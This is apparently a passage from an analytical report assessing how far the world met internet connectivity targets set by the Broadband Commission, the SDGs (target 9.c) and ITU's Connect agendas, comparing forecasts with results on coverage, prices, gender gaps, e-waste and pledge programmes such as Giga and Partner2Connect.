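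The 2025 figures come from ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025). ITU reported that the global medians had fallen further by 2026, to 1.2% for mobile data and 2.3% for a fixed line. As groups, landlocked developing countries and small island states each met the limit for mobile data for the first time that year. Three in ten economies still missed the limit for both mobile data and fixed lines.

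The fifth row matches the target's wording, because the Commission asked for affordable prices "in low- and middle-income countries". By that standard the world missed the target by a wide margin. A global median includes rich countries, where a package was already cheap, so it is a poor measure of prices in the countries the target was for. It also gives a small island the same weight as India. If the aim was for most people in poorer countries to live somewhere with cheap mobile data, the measure would need to weight each country by its population, and the result could be considerably better than 40%.

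It is also uncertain whether the number of poorer countries meeting the target rose. The Broadband Commission counted 62 low- and middle-income economies in 2023. The count was 65 in the June 2025 review but 54 in ITU's figures for 2025, even though the number of economies worldwide that met the limit for mobile data rose by six that year. The drop from 65 to 54 more likely reflects a change in the package, the income groups or the countries with data than prices rising above 2% in eleven poorer countries, which someone would almost certainly have remarked on.

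The least developed countries missed the target on any reading. In 2026 their median price for mobile data was three times the limit. It was also above the 5% that the Commission had wanted all developing countries to reach by 2015, so at least half of the least developed countries with price data had still not met that earlier target eleven years after its deadline. ITU may price a larger data allowance now than it did then, which would make this comparison somewhat harsh.

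A country can meet the target even if ordinary people cannot afford to go online. Where incomes are unequal, most people earn less than the average, so a package priced at 2% of average income takes a larger share of a poor family's income. Two gigabytes is also not much data. According to ITU, the average mobile broadband subscription used 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 in high-income countries in 2026.

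The target also leaves out the price of a phone. ITU and UNESCO cite a 2020 survey of 70 countries by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a group that campaigns for lower prices. It found that nearly 2.5 billion people lived in countries where the cheapest smartphone cost at least a quarter of average monthly income. In Sierra Leone it cost six months' pay. India had some of the cheapest mobile data in the world, yet the cheapest smartphone from its leading operator cost about twice the average monthly income. A country can meet the 2% target while a large part of its population has no device to use the data on.

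### National broadband plans

The target for national broadband plans should have been the easiest of the seven, because a plan is an output commitment. But by the Broadband Commission's count, the number of countries with a plan fell from 165 in 2021 to 155 in 2022, because some plans had expired and governments had not renewed them. In the June 2025 review, ITU and UNESCO gave a higher figure of 170 for 2022, and 167 for 2024.

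The two counts for 2022 differ by 15 countries, more than either series fell. One count may include more kinds of document, or governments may have reported plans late. Both series show a decline, and both are well short of including every country. A count of 167 is 86% of ITU's 194 member states.

These counts probably overstate governments' progress. The target requires a "funded" plan, while the figures include any plan or strategic document that emphasises broadband, with or without a budget. The Broadband Commission warned that it matters how far governments put their plans into practice. But a government whose plan lapsed did not necessarily lose interest. ITU and UNESCO thought that governments had largely stopped making separate broadband plans and moved on to wider digital strategies and, increasingly, AI strategies. In August 2024, for example, Uganda launched a National Digital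 Agenda Strategy that covers education, skills and online safety as well as connections.

Plans of this kind expire. Belize's digital agenda covers 2022 to 2025, so it ran out in the year by which every country was supposed to have one. A government that publishes a plan and never updates it will count as meeting the target for a few years and then as missing it. The other numbers in this section rise largely because technology gets cheaper, but the number of valid plans will fall unless officials keep writing new ones.

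### Equality between men and women

The seventh target is gender equality "across all targets", which is hard to interpret. Men and women cannot have different shares of a national broadband plan, and a mobile package generally costs the same for both. In practice, the Commission looked mainly at equality in internet use.

The measure of gender equality was the share of women online divided by the share of men online. This ratio rose from 0.90 in 2019 to 0.94 in 2024, according to ITU and UNESCO, which closed 40% of the gap to full equality. But in its next edition, ITU reported that 71% of women and 77% of men were online in 2025, a ratio of 0.92, and in 2026 it again reported 0.94. At this level of precision, it is hard to tell whether the ratio changed after 2024.

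In the least developed countries the ratio worsened, from 0.74 in 2019 to 0.70 in 2024. The number of women using the internet there grew, but the number of men grew faster. These countries also have the most people still to connect, so the global ratio could stop improving as they account for more of the new users.

The ratio tends to rise as more people get online, even if the gap in percentage points stays the same. If 50% of men and 45% of women are online, the ratio is 0.90. If those figures rise to 90% and 85%, the gap is still five points, but the ratio is 0.94. Among people who are offline, however, the imbalance grows from 11 women for every 10 men to 15 for every 10. The official ratio improved between 2019 and 2023, but the Broadband Commission reported that women who did not use the internet outnumbered men who did not by 11% in 2019 and by 17% in 2023. Both measures are correct,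 and a fair assessment needs both, because the ratio describes who has gained access and the offline count describes who still lacks it.

### Skills, payments and small businesses

The three targets that the Commission added in 2018 had the weakest data. For digital skills, it wanted 60% of young people and adults to reach "at least a minimum level of proficiency", but statisticians had not agreed on what that minimum was. ITU and UNESCO explain that early frameworks divided skills into basic, intermediate and advanced. Newer ones cover what people have done in five areas, such as sending messages with attachments, changing privacy settings or checking whether information is reliable. Most of the data is self-reported, and some people understate their abilities while others exaggerate them.

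Few countries collect even these answers. ITU has data on online safety from 24 countries and on problem-solving from 41. In the median country with data, 90% of people are online, so these countries are far from typical. The figures also cover only internet users, while the target covers everyone. For 60% of the population to have the skills, about 81% of users would need them, since 74% of people were online in 2025. ITU found that most users in the countries with data have basic skills and that more advanced skills develop more slowly, which is too vague to show whether the world reached 60%.

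The target for small businesses had no baseline and no agreed meaning. The Commission wanted to "improve connectivity" by 50% in each sector between 2018 and 2025. ITU and UNESCO took this to mean halving the share of businesses that are offline, so a sector with 40% of its businesses connected would have to reach 70%. It could equally mean raising the connected share by half, from 40% to 60%, but that would be impossible in sectors where more than two-thirds of businesses were already connected.

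Most poorer countries have no figures by size of business. In the European Union, 93% of small firms had a fixed broadband connection in 2023, but the survey left out firms with fewer than ten workers, which are the most likely to be offline. In a World Bank survey of 3,325 very small businesses in seven African countries, about 7% used the internet for work, ranging from 1% in Rwanda to 24% in South Africa. Most of the owners said they did not need it, and better networks alone would not have changed that. The Commission's reporting includes no similar survey from 2018 that would show a trend.

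Digital payments were the one clear success. In 2021, 64% of people aged 15 and over made or received a digital payment, according to the World Bank survey that the Broadband Commission used. The target was 40% of the whole population, and about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Even if nobody under 15 used digital payments, roughly 48% of the whole population did, so the world met the target at least four years early.

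That suggests the target was too low, although the pandemic also pushed many people towards digital payments. The definition was also generous, since one payment in a year counted as using financial services. Of 1.75 billion registered mobile money accounts in 2023, about 1 billion were not used every month. Countries also varied widely around the global average. In 2025 ITU and UNESCO noted that many poorer countries had not reached 40%, although the Commission had earlier expected them to do so by the deadline.

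### The end of the Commission

The Broadband Commission closed when its targets expired at the end of 2025. Its farewell message listed its output over fifteen years, including more than 100 publications, over 70 policy recommendations and 15 editions of its annual report, but gave no results for the seven targets. Some of its work continues in other projects, such as the school connection programme Giga.

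The closest thing to a final assessment is ITU and UNESCO's review of June 2025, six months before the deadline. They concluded that the targets "have not yet been achieved", despite progress in some areas. They made no exception for the payments target, although their own figures showed that the world had met it, and said only that the data on it were rather old. Most of the other results were for 2024 or earlier, so the review could not establish whether two parts of the user target, where the margin was a single point, would be met.

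Scoring the 2025 goals properly required figures for that year. ITU published its first estimates in the last months of 2025 and revised ones in November 2026, almost a year after the Commission had closed.

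## The promise of universal internet in the poorest countries by 2020, and the other SDG technology indicators

The Broadband Commission wanted 35% of people in the least developed countries to be online by 2025. In September 2015, the UN General Assembly had already set a much harder target of universal access in the same countries by 2020. This is target 9.c of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), a set of 17 goals and 169 targets that mostly run to 2030.

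### What governments promised

In Target 9.c, governments agreed to "significantly increase access to information and communications technology" and to "strive to provide universal and affordable access to the Internet" in the least developed countries. "Significantly" is so vague that almost any growth would meet the first commitment. "Universal" is much more definite, but governments agreed only to "strive" for it. Since nobody defined what counts as striving, it would be very hard to show that a government had broken the promise.

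Both the phrase and the year had appeared in the 2011 Istanbul Programme of Action, a ten-year UN plan for these countries. In it, governments agreed to "strive to provide 100 per cent access to the Internet by 2020", according to ITU's *Connectivity in the Least Developed Countries* (2021). That probably explains why 9.c was due ten years before most of the other targets. Governments kept the earlier plan's deadline even though that plan was nearly half over and only about one person in ten in these countries was online.

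Descriptions of target 9.c soon dropped the word "strive". The Alliance for Affordable Internet (A4AI), a campaign group, summed up the agreement as "Everyone should have access to the Internet". In 2021 the head of ITU's development bureau and the UN's High Representative for the least developed countries wrote that all of these countries "were supposed to have reached" the target by 2020. As a pledge, 9.c commits governments to almost nothing, but the officials responsible for it treated it as a target with a level and a date, so it is fair to score it as one.

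### Counting people within range of a signal

The official indicator, 9.c.1, measures mobile coverage and counts people "irrespective of whether or not they are mobile phone subscribers or users". It has no price component, so it also doesn't measure whether access is "affordable".

The result then depends on the type of network. In 2015, 2G networks already reached 86% of people in the least developed countries, while 3G, the first generation of mobile technology with broadband capability, reached 53%. ITU originally used 2G to assess the target but switched to 3G for the UN's 2020 progress chart because 3G offers a gateway to the internet. This made the test harder and much closer to the target's wording.

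| Measure, least developed countries | 2015 | 2020 | Share of the gap to 95% closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within range of at least 2G | 86% | 89% | 33% |
| Within range of at least 3G | 53% | 76% | 55% |
| Using the internet | 10.7% | 27.6% | 20% |

On the old measure of 2G coverage, the poorest countries were only six percentage points short of 95% in 2020, and an official could have called the target nearly met, but measured by internet use they had closed a fifth of the gap. The coverage figures are from ITU in October 2020, and the internet use figures are from the UN's 2023 yearbook.

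The 95% in the table is ITU's usual threshold for "universal", which allows for people who never want to connect, but ITU has also used other figures. In 2020 it referred to a target of 98% for 3G coverage. In the text of its 2021 report it chose 93%, the world average at the time, while a chart in the same report uses 95%. A4AI set its threshold at 90% of people online. Governments had adopted a target of "universal" access without deciding how many people that meant, and five years later the statisticians still had not agreed on a threshold.

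### Three statements about the same target

ITU made the most pessimistic forecast only two months after governments adopted the target. In November 2015, its *Measuring the Information Society Report 2015* (2015) forecast that internet use in the least developed countries would be 16% in 2020, short of even ITU's own, much lower target of 20%. A4AI's *Affordability Report 2015/16* (2016), published in February 2016, repeated the forecast and added A4AI's estimate that these countries would not reach universal access until 2042 if trends continued.

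By January 2018 the official outlook had changed completely. UN (2018) announced that the world's least developed countries were "on Target to Achieve Universal and Affordable Internet by 2020", with mobile broadband coverage expected to reach 97% on average. The announcement launched *ICTs, LDCs and the SDGs* (ITU, 2018), a joint report by ITU and the UN office for these countries.

In 2021 ITU reported that two of the 46 countries had met the target.

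The forecasts for 2020 that ITU made along the way did very unequally well:

| Forecast made | Forecast for 2020 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 16% of people online | 25% to 28% | 9 to 12 points too low |
| January 2018 | Under 25% of people online | 25% to 28% | Up to about 3 points too low |
| January 2018 | 97% average mobile broadband coverage | 76% | 21 points too high |
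| January 2018 | Average price below 5% of income | 6.8% | Missed, though for a larger package |

The range for internet use comes from two publications, ITU's 2021 report and the UN's 2023 yearbook. ITU has since lowered its estimates for these countries. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2023) has 36% of their people online, more than the 34% ITU now gives for 2025. The figure for 2020 has probably come down too. But the forecast of 16% was below even ITU's lowest estimate for 2020, which was 19% and was made in October, before the year was over.

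### Why the forecast of 16% was too low

ITU estimated at the time that 9.5% of people in the least developed countries were online at the end of 2015, and that internet use there had grown by an average of 28.4% a year since 2005. At that rate, the share online would have reached 9.5% × 1.284⁵ = 33% in 2020. ITU's forecast of only 16% implied that growth would drop to about 11% a year. On the UN yearbook's figures, growth was about 21% a year. ITU was right to expect a slowdown, since growth rates that high rarely last, but it expected one that was far too sharp.

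A4AI had presented its forecast as a warning of what would happen "without urgent reform", and as a campaign group it had reasons to choose a pessimistic one. Nobody can tell how much of the forecast's error was due to reforms governments later made.

Its other date, 2042, may be optimistic. Internet use in the least developed countries was 34% in 2025, and would have to rise by 3.3 percentage points a year to reach 90% by 2042. Between 2015 and 2025 it rose by about 2.3 points a year, although this figure mixes two editions of the data. At that pace it would reach 90% around 2049. Growth could well pick up, because these countries are now at the stage where new technologies often spread fastest. Even so, a forecast that looked very pessimistic beside the 2018 announcement is now entirely plausible.

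The date was also an average across very different countries. A4AI extrapolated each country's trend from the previous 15 years and estimated that none of the 14 least developed countries in its table would reach 90% by 2020. Nepal would get there first, in about 2030, after another 15 years. Bangladesh would need 25 years and Sierra Leone 40.

### How the UN could announce that the countries were on target

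The 2018 announcement was based on coverage and price, not use. ITU and the UN office reasoned that if recent growth continued, the average person in these countries would live within range of mobile broadband by 2020, and a basic package would cost less than 5% of average income. The target was within reach under that definition of "access".

Directly below this conclusion, under a separate heading in the report's summary, ITU forecast that fewer than one person in four would be online by 2020. It blamed a lack of skills, which it measured by secondary school enrolment because many internet users in these countries were students or had recently left school. It expected enrolment to rise by only two percentage points between 2016 and 2020. ITU thus used one heading to report that nearly everyone would have a signal and the next to report that most people would not use it, and it saw no contradiction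 between them. The Broadband Commission chose its goal of 35% online by 2025 in the same year as the report.

The coverage forecast was wrong as well, for a simpler reason. ITU had fitted a straight line to a few years of rapid growth:

| Mobile broadband coverage | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 61% | 69% | 78% | 88% | 97% |
| Actual | 62% | 68% | 72% | 74% | 76% |

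The forecast added about nine percentage points a year. One more year at that rate would have put coverage at 106%, which should have been a warning that a straight line was the wrong shape. Growth was already slowing when the report came out, and by 2019 it had fallen to two points a year. ITU later blamed limited competition, operators' doubts about demand, a shortage of radio spectrum and too little sharing of masts and cables. The 2018 chart had a note below it saying that the projections were "not official ITU projections", but the UN still used 97% in its announcement.

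Averages also hid large differences between countries. In 2017, 36 of the 47 countries then on the list still had prices above 5% of average income, and the median price the year before was 10%. Although the countries were described as "overall" on track, ITU sorted them into three groups by coverage, prices and school enrolment, and said the lowest group was unlikely to reach the target by 2020.

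The UN dropped most of these qualifications from its press release, including the condition that recent growth had to continue, the note about unofficial projections and the forecast for internet use. It mentioned "capacity constraints in ICT skills" near the end. The good news came from the report itself, which has a heading with almost the same claim. But an aid agency planning an online health or education service in 2018 needed to know how many people would be online in 2020, and the UN left out its good forecast of that number.

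Optimism had faded by October 2019, when a Broadband Commission working group led by the World Bank expected Africa to miss the target on both access and affordability, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Most of the least developed countries are in Africa. The group instead proposed universal access in Africa by 2030, at an estimated cost of $100 billion.

### Two countries out of 46

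For its 2021 assessment, ITU required a country to have 95% mobile broadband coverage and a price of no more than 2% of average income. Bangladesh and Bhutan, which have little in common, both passed. Bangladesh had 165 million people, mostly on flat and densely populated land, and four competing phone companies. Bhutan is a small mountain country with two phone companies. Its regulator pushed prices down, and a public fund paid to extend networks to remote households.

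ITU found that 26 of the other countries had met neither requirement and were not close to doing so. Another six had met one and nearly met the other. In its web summary of the report, ITU counts more strictly and reports that 38 countries met neither, four met only the coverage requirement and two met only the price requirement.

Counting only the two countries that met the target makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was. Bangladesh had almost 16% of the population of the least developed countries, so about one person in six lived in a country that met the target. ITU had also lowered the price limit from 5% of income in the 2018 forecast to 2%, and raised the data package from 500 megabytes to 1.5 gigabytes. Seven more countries met the old limit of 5%. But the average price was 6.8% of income (13.9% in the web summary, for a package of the same size), so the group as a whole would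 have missed that limit too. The rule changes also don't explain the 21-point shortfall in coverage.

In another way, the count was generous. Bangladesh is not among the countries where ITU estimated that at least 30% of people used the internet in 2020. So a country could meet ITU's test for "universal and affordable access" while more than two thirds of its people did not use the internet.

Across the group, the number of internet users almost doubled between 2016 and 2020, from 132 million to 260 million. The spread of networks did little to reduce the usage gap:

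| Least developed countries | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mobile broadband signal | 38% | 24% | 12% |
| Signal, but not online | 49% | 51% | 54% |
| Online | 14% | 25% | 34% |

The 2025 column combines ITU's estimate of internet use with the coverage figure in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Coverage was 88% in 2025, nine points below what the UN had expected for 2020. It has grown by 2.4 points a year since the deadline. At that rate it would reach 95% in about 2028, or later if remote areas slow the growth.

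Governments have not given the target a new date. ITU still reports on it every year. In 2026 it wrote that the 12% without a signal "falls short" of target 9.c. It did not mention the much larger group who have a signal but are offline.

### Why people with a signal stay offline

ITU and A4AI disagreed about the main obstacle. A4AI thought most people were offline because they could not afford a connection. It calculated that 500 megabytes of data cost 15.2% of average income in the least developed countries in 2014, and that it cost more than 5% of income for 69% of people in the ones it studied.

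In 2021 ITU thought the price of data was unlikely to keep people offline altogether, because operators sell much smaller packages than those in the official statistics, some lasting only an hour. It cited a survey that the research group LIRNEasia ran in eight least developed countries in 2017 and 2018. On average, 78% of respondents said their main reason for not using the internet was that they didn't know what it was, 12% had no device, and only 1% or 2% found it too expensive.

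These answers probably understate the importance of cost. Some people may never have heard of the internet because nobody near them can afford it, and they would not name price as the obstacle. Phones are also expensive. In the least developed countries covered by A4AI's later price survey, the cheapest smartphone cost 95% of average monthly income. Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that cheaper data alone would have brought most people online by 2020.

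Some people who said they were offline may have been online. ITU noted that people in several surveys denied using the internet although they used social media, and that surveys of the same country sometimes gave very different results. A few countries had no recent survey, mostly because they were very small or at war.

### The other technology indicators

The SDGs have several more indicators for digital technology, spread across the goals on education, gender equality and international partnerships. None of the five in this table belongs to a target with a number:

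| Indicator | Level and date in the target | Latest value | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4.1 ICT skills | "Substantially increase" skills by 2030 | 57% to 83% of internet users have basic skills, depending on the area | 40 countries with comparable skill levels |
| 4.a.1 Internet in schools | None | About half of schools online | Rough global estimate |
| 5.b.1 Mobile phone ownership by sex | None | 77% of women and girls, 82% of men and boys in 2024 | Surveys, with large gaps in poor countries |
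| 17.6.1 Fixed broadband | None | 20 subscriptions per 100 people in 2025 | Counts of subscriptions |
| 17.8.1 Internet use | No level; the date, 2017, is for a technology bank | 74% in 2025 | Surveys, with estimates to fill gaps |

The skills figures come from ITU and are based on the questions about recent activities described in the previous section. Communication skills are the most common, at 83% of internet users, and online safety skills the least common, at 57%. These are unweighted averages across countries, so a small country counts as much as a large one. Ninety countries have submitted some data since 2020, but few have covered every type of skill. The target is only to "substantially increase" the number of people with relevant skills, so almost any rise could meet it, provided enough countries had figures from two different years to show one.

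For schools, the official indicator covers basic services including electricity and sanitation as well as internet access. Many schools still lack these services, particularly in the least developed countries, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Quality education*. Giga, the school connection programme, estimates that half of the world's roughly six million schools are offline. Governments had aimed to connect schools by 2015 under the targets of the 2003 summit, so by that estimate about three million schools are still unconnected more than a decade after the deadline.

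Phone ownership is the only one of the five indicators whose official definition includes a split by sex. Women were about 7% less likely than men to own a mobile phone in 2024, compared with 9.4% in 2021. In the least developed countries they were 23% less likely. ITU's 2021 report has survey results for only 22 of the 46 countries, so the average for the group is uncertain. The results vary widely. In Chad, 71% of men and 32% of women had a phone, while in Lesotho and in São Tomé and Príncipe women were slightly more likely than men to have one.

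Fixed broadband is an odd measure for its target, which is about international cooperation and sharing knowledge. Subscriptions grew by 5.9% a year between 2015 and 2025, according to the UN's *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026). The richest regions had 36 to 38 per 100 people in 2024, while sub-Saharan Africa and South and Central Asia had fewer than five. A household usually shares one line, so 20 subscriptions per 100 people give well over 20% of people access. Fixed lines hardly matter in the least developed countries, which had 13 million fixed broadband subscriptions in 2020 and 351 million mobile ones.

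Internet use would have been the most natural test of 9.c, but it is an indicator for target 17.8 instead. In that target, governments agreed to have a technology bank for the least developed countries fully running by 2017, which is an output commitment, and to "enhance the use of enabling technology", for which they set no level or date. The UN lists the rise in internet use from 40% of the world in 2015 to 74% in 2025 among the main achievements of the SDGs. The increase is large, but no SDG target specifies how large it was meant to be.

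The indicator also shows how easily a reported trend can disappear. In its 2025 update, ITU reported that 189 million more men than women were online in 2024, down from 277 million in 2021. A year later, the UN put the gap for 2025 at 280 million. The gap is very unlikely to have grown by half in one year, so ITU must have revised its estimates, which erased the improvement it had reported.

The share of all SDG indicators with good data coverage across countries has risen from about a third to almost 70%, though the UN counts gender equality among the areas where progress was slowest. Many poor countries rely on foreign aid to pay for their surveys, and aid fell by 23% in 2025. National statistical offices are already reporting cuts, including to household surveys, so the figures for 2030 could be based on fewer surveys than those for 2025.

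## ITU's own targets and the promise of universal connectivity by 2030

The governments that adopted the SDGs have also set targets as members of ITU, in three rounds. The Connect 2020 Agenda of 2014 had 17 targets for 2020. The Connect 2030 Agenda followed in 2018, but its numerical targets were for 2023. A revised version in 2022 set targets for 2030. The first set was closer to an aspiration than a plan, since it described the change ITU wanted to see in the world, according to the union's press briefing *Connect 2020* (2014).

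| | Target for 2020 | Target for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Households with internet access | 55% | 65% |
| People online | 60% | 70% |
| Price | 40% more affordable | 25% more affordable than in 2017 |
| Electronic waste | Volume cut by 50% | 30% recycled; laws in 50% of countries |

The figures for 2023 come from ITU's *Goal 1* and ITU's *Goal 3*, two web pages that track the agenda.

### The results for 2020

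The targets for internet users were the most successful. The world just missed its 60% target, with 59.6% of people online in 2020, and the least developed countries passed their target of 20%. The developing world almost certainly reached its 50% target too. High-income countries have about 18% of the world's population. Even if everyone there had been online, the remaining 41.6 percentage points of the world figure would have come from the other 82% of people, so at least 51% of them were online.

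The price target is impossible to score properly because the member states gave no base year and did not say which services had to become more affordable. ITU no longer produces a world figure for the household target, partly because people who share phones and use mobile data interpret "household internet access" in different ways.

The member states also asked for the assessment too early. The 2014 resolution required ITU's Council to report on progress to the next conference, which met in 2018, two years before the deadline. ITU's *Report on the implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2022), written for the conference after that, already tracked the Connect 2030 targets instead. ITU's *Connect 2030* web page now gives 2014 as the year ITU first adopted that agenda, so its readers would not learn that there had been a 2020 deadline.

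### The results for 2023

ITU did publish final results for the next set of targets, in its *Report on the implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2024). It revised some of those results in its *Four-year report on the implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2026).

| Target for 2023 | Baseline | Result | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of people online | About 50% in 2018 | 69% | 95% |
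| Internet access 25% more affordable | 2017 | Mobile data 36% cheaper relative to income | Over 100% |
| 50% more broadband subscriptions | 2017 | Fixed up 45.6%, mobile up 48.2% | 91% and 96% |
| 30% of electronic waste recycled | 20% in 2016 | 22.3% in 2022 | 23% |
| Electronic waste laws in half of all countries (about 97) | 67 in 2017 | 81 | 47% |
| Emergency telecommunication plans in all countries | 66% in 2020 | 83% | 50% |
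| Innovation policies in all countries | 66 in 2016 | 97 | 24% |

ITU concluded in 2024 that "much" of the plan "was fulfilled". The world clearly met only one of these seven targets, the one on price, and came close on internet users and subscriptions. ITU's final results do not cover the household target.

The first three targets depended mainly on companies selling cheaper services to more people, and the world closed over 90% of the gap on each. The last three required governments to pass a law or write a plan, and the world closed half or less of the gap on each. That is surprising, since laws and plans are output commitments. But a target for all countries requires nearly 200 governments to act, and most had little to lose by ignoring it.

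Some of these scores are uncertain. ITU's 2024 report gives the share of countries with emergency plans in 2020 as 66% in one place and 25% in another. Governments closed 50% of the gap if the first figure is right, and 77% if the second is. The innovation figure counts any innovation policy, although the target was for policies on telecommunications.

In 2026, ITU reported much lower subscription growth than it had in 2024, at 19.2% for fixed lines and 21.0% for mobile, but did not say what period the new figures covered. Growth of 45.6% over six years is equivalent to about 21% over three, and 48.2% to about 22%, so the newer figures probably start in 2020 rather than 2017 and should not be compared with the 50% target.

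ITU first estimated that 67% of people were online in 2023, three points below its 70% target. Its revised estimate is only one point below. On current estimates, the world reached 70% in 2024, a year late. If growth had continued from 2018 at its 2015 to 2019 pace, about 67% of people would have been online in 2023, so the target was about three points above the earlier trend and the revised result about two points above it. The pandemic probably explains most of the gain above the trend. ISPreview, a British broadband website, reports that internet use grew by 11% in 2020, the fastest in a decade, though new data from India accounted for part of the jump.

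### Electronic waste

The electronic waste target is a useful contrast because market growth made it harder to meet. Connecting more people meant more phones and routers, all of which eventually become waste. The official figures also cover anything with a plug or a battery, including many goods over which telecommunication ministries have no authority.

In 2014, ITU's members adopted a target of halving the volume of "redundant e-waste" by 2020, without defining the term or giving a baseline. By March 2017 they were still working on a roadmap and a way to measure progress, according to ITU's *Progress and roadmap for the implementation of the Connect 2020 Agenda* (2017). ITU issued a guideline in November 2018, four years after the target. StandICT.eu's *Guideline on implementing the e-waste reduction target of the Connect 2020 Agenda* describes it as meant to help countries take "their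 first step", starting with an inventory of their waste. In December 2020, as the deadline passed, ITU replaced that guideline with one for the next set of targets.

Electronic waste is the only target here on which the world moved a long way in the wrong direction. The target was to halve the 2014 volume, to about 22 million tonnes. Instead, the volume rose by about 21% to 53.6 million tonnes in 2019, and reached 62 million tonnes in 2022.

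For 2023, the members set a target for the share of waste recycled instead of the volume of waste. That share fell from 20% in 2016 to around 17% in 2019, then rose to 22.3% in 2022. ITU called this "good progress", but the amount not recycled grew from about 44 million tonnes in 2019 to 48 million in 2022. ITU expects the recycling rate to fall to 20% by 2030 because waste is growing faster than recycling.

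Results for the target on laws look better, but most of the increase came early. The number of countries with a law or policy on electronic waste rose from 67 in 2017 to 78 in 2019, and then by only three in the next four years. Countries that passed a law by 2019 had probably started work on it before ITU adopted the target.

The climate targets were even harder to assess. The 2020 target was a 30% cut in emissions per device. For 2023, ITU's members wanted digital technology to save 30% more emissions in the rest of the economy than in 2015, but ITU's page on the target lists the result as "No data available". As a substitute, ITU used telecommunication companies' own emissions from running networks, which fell from 135 million tonnes in 2020 to 133 million in 2023 but don't measure savings in the rest of the economy.

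### Targets for 2030, mostly without numbers

The member states revised the agenda again in 2022. ITU's *Connect 2030 Agenda for global telecommunication/information and communication technology* (2022) refers to the strategic plan for 2024 to 2027 instead of attaching a list of targets, as the 2014 resolution did. That plan has 12 targets for 2030, including "universal access to the Internet by all individuals", digital skills for a "majority" of people and a "significant improvement" in what technology does for the climate. The climate target replaced the numerical targets for electronic waste.

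In 2014, ITU advised making targets concrete and measurable, but its 2026 report had no world figures for household internet access, businesses' internet use or people's use of online government services. Only eight countries had data on overall digital skills, and the share of internet users with basic skills ranged from 16% to 74%.

ITU still sets its threshold for "universal" at 95%. In April 2022, ITU and the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy announced a separate list of 15 connectivity targets for 2030, according to Access Partnership's *ITU and UN Tech Envoy Announce Digital Connectivity Targets*. These targets define "universal" more strictly, as everyone aged 15 or over and all households, businesses and schools, according to Telecom Review Asia's *ITU and UN tech envoy chart path to universal meaningful connectivity*.

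The world has arguably already met one of the 12 targets, universal broadband coverage, if the threshold is 95%. In 2026, 97% of people lived within range of at least a 3G network. If the standard is 4G, coverage was 93% in 2025, below the threshold.

### How fast internet use would have to grow

With 76% of the world's people online in 2026, the arithmetic for 2030 is short:

- To reach 95%: (95 − 76) / 4 = 4.75 percentage points a year.
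- To reach 100%: (100 − 76) / 4 = 6 points a year.

The share of people online rose by two points in the past year, and by an average of 2.3 points a year since 2023. At two points a year, it would reach 84% in 2030, 95% in about 2036 and 100% in 2038. Reaching 100% by 2030 would take gains of about six points a year for four years, and the yearly gain has come close to that only in 2020. Even reaching 95% by 2030 would take about 400 million new users a year, not counting population growth, compared with 200 million in the past year.

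A straight-line projection is probably too optimistic. Growth in high-income countries has nearly stopped before reaching the official threshold, with 92% of people online in 2023 and 93% in 2026. To reach it by 2030, the rest of the world would have to pass the rich countries' current level. In low-income countries, the share of people online would have to rise from 32% by almost 16 points a year.

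ITU does not seem to expect universal internet use by 2030 either. In its 2026 report, it wrote that the gap for the least developed countries "is not expected to close anytime soon". The target will almost certainly be missed, and anyone planning a service for 2030 should assume that about one person in six will still be offline.

### Giga and Partner2Connect

ITU runs two programmes meant to help close the gap. Giga, its joint project with the UN children's agency UNICEF, aims to connect every school to the internet by 2030. By March 2026 it had mapped more than 2 million schools, about a third of the world's total, in over 140 countries. The map helps ministries and phone companies see where connections are missing, but someone still has to pay for them.

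To connect the roughly 3 million schools that are still offline, Giga and its partners would need to reach 750,000 a year, or about 2,000 a day. Progress is hard to track because the data do not yet show a global trend. In 2024, about half of primary schools had computers and the internet for teaching, compared with more than 70% of upper secondary schools. ITU considers its indicator inadequate because the threshold of 500 megabytes a month is far below what a school needs.

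Partner2Connect, launched in 2021, collects pledges from companies, governments and other organisations. In May 2023 ITU set a goal of $100 billion in pledges by 2026. ITU's *Partner2Connect* (2025) attributes the goal to Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin.

| Date | Total pledged |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | $29 billion |
| End of 2023 | $37 billion |
| March 2024 | $46 billion |
| March 2025 | $73 billion |
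| March 2026 | $82 billion |
| 8 July 2026 | Over $100 billion |

ITU (2026) announced that the coalition had reached the goal almost six months early. Pledges grew by about $9 billion in the year to March 2026, then by more than $18 billion in the next four months. A few large pledges can move the total a lot. The Saudi phone company Mobily alone pledged $1.715 billion in 2026, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay.

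However, the goal was for money pledged, so the coalition could meet it before anyone spent any of the money. There is much less evidence on spending. In its first annual report, ITU (2022) described progress only for pledgers that had sent in an update, and organisations with good news are more likely to send one. In July 2026 ITU said projects were under way in more than 190 countries, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa benefits from connectivity milestone*, but a project can be under way with most of its budget unspent.

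Checking results would be harder still, because it means counting the people who are online only because of a pledge. Phone companies build networks as their ordinary business, so some of the $100 billion would probably have been spent without the coalition. ITU estimates that connecting everyone by 2030 would cost $2.6 to $2.8 trillion, including skills, affordable prices and policy work, so the pledges cover less than 4% of the cost even if all of the money is new.

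### The 2025 summit review and the Doha conference

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed its 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which could have changed these dates. The summit's yearly forum now has a mandate through 2035, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity*. The mandate gives governments another decade of meetings but doesn't set a new deadline for the ten targets of 2003.

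ITU's members had already moved that deadline on paper. Their 2014 resolution described the summit's targets as serving objectives "to be achieved by 2015". The 2022 version has nearly the same sentence, but it also mentions the SDGs and ends "to be achieved by 2030". A reader could easily conclude that the old targets had always been due in 2030.

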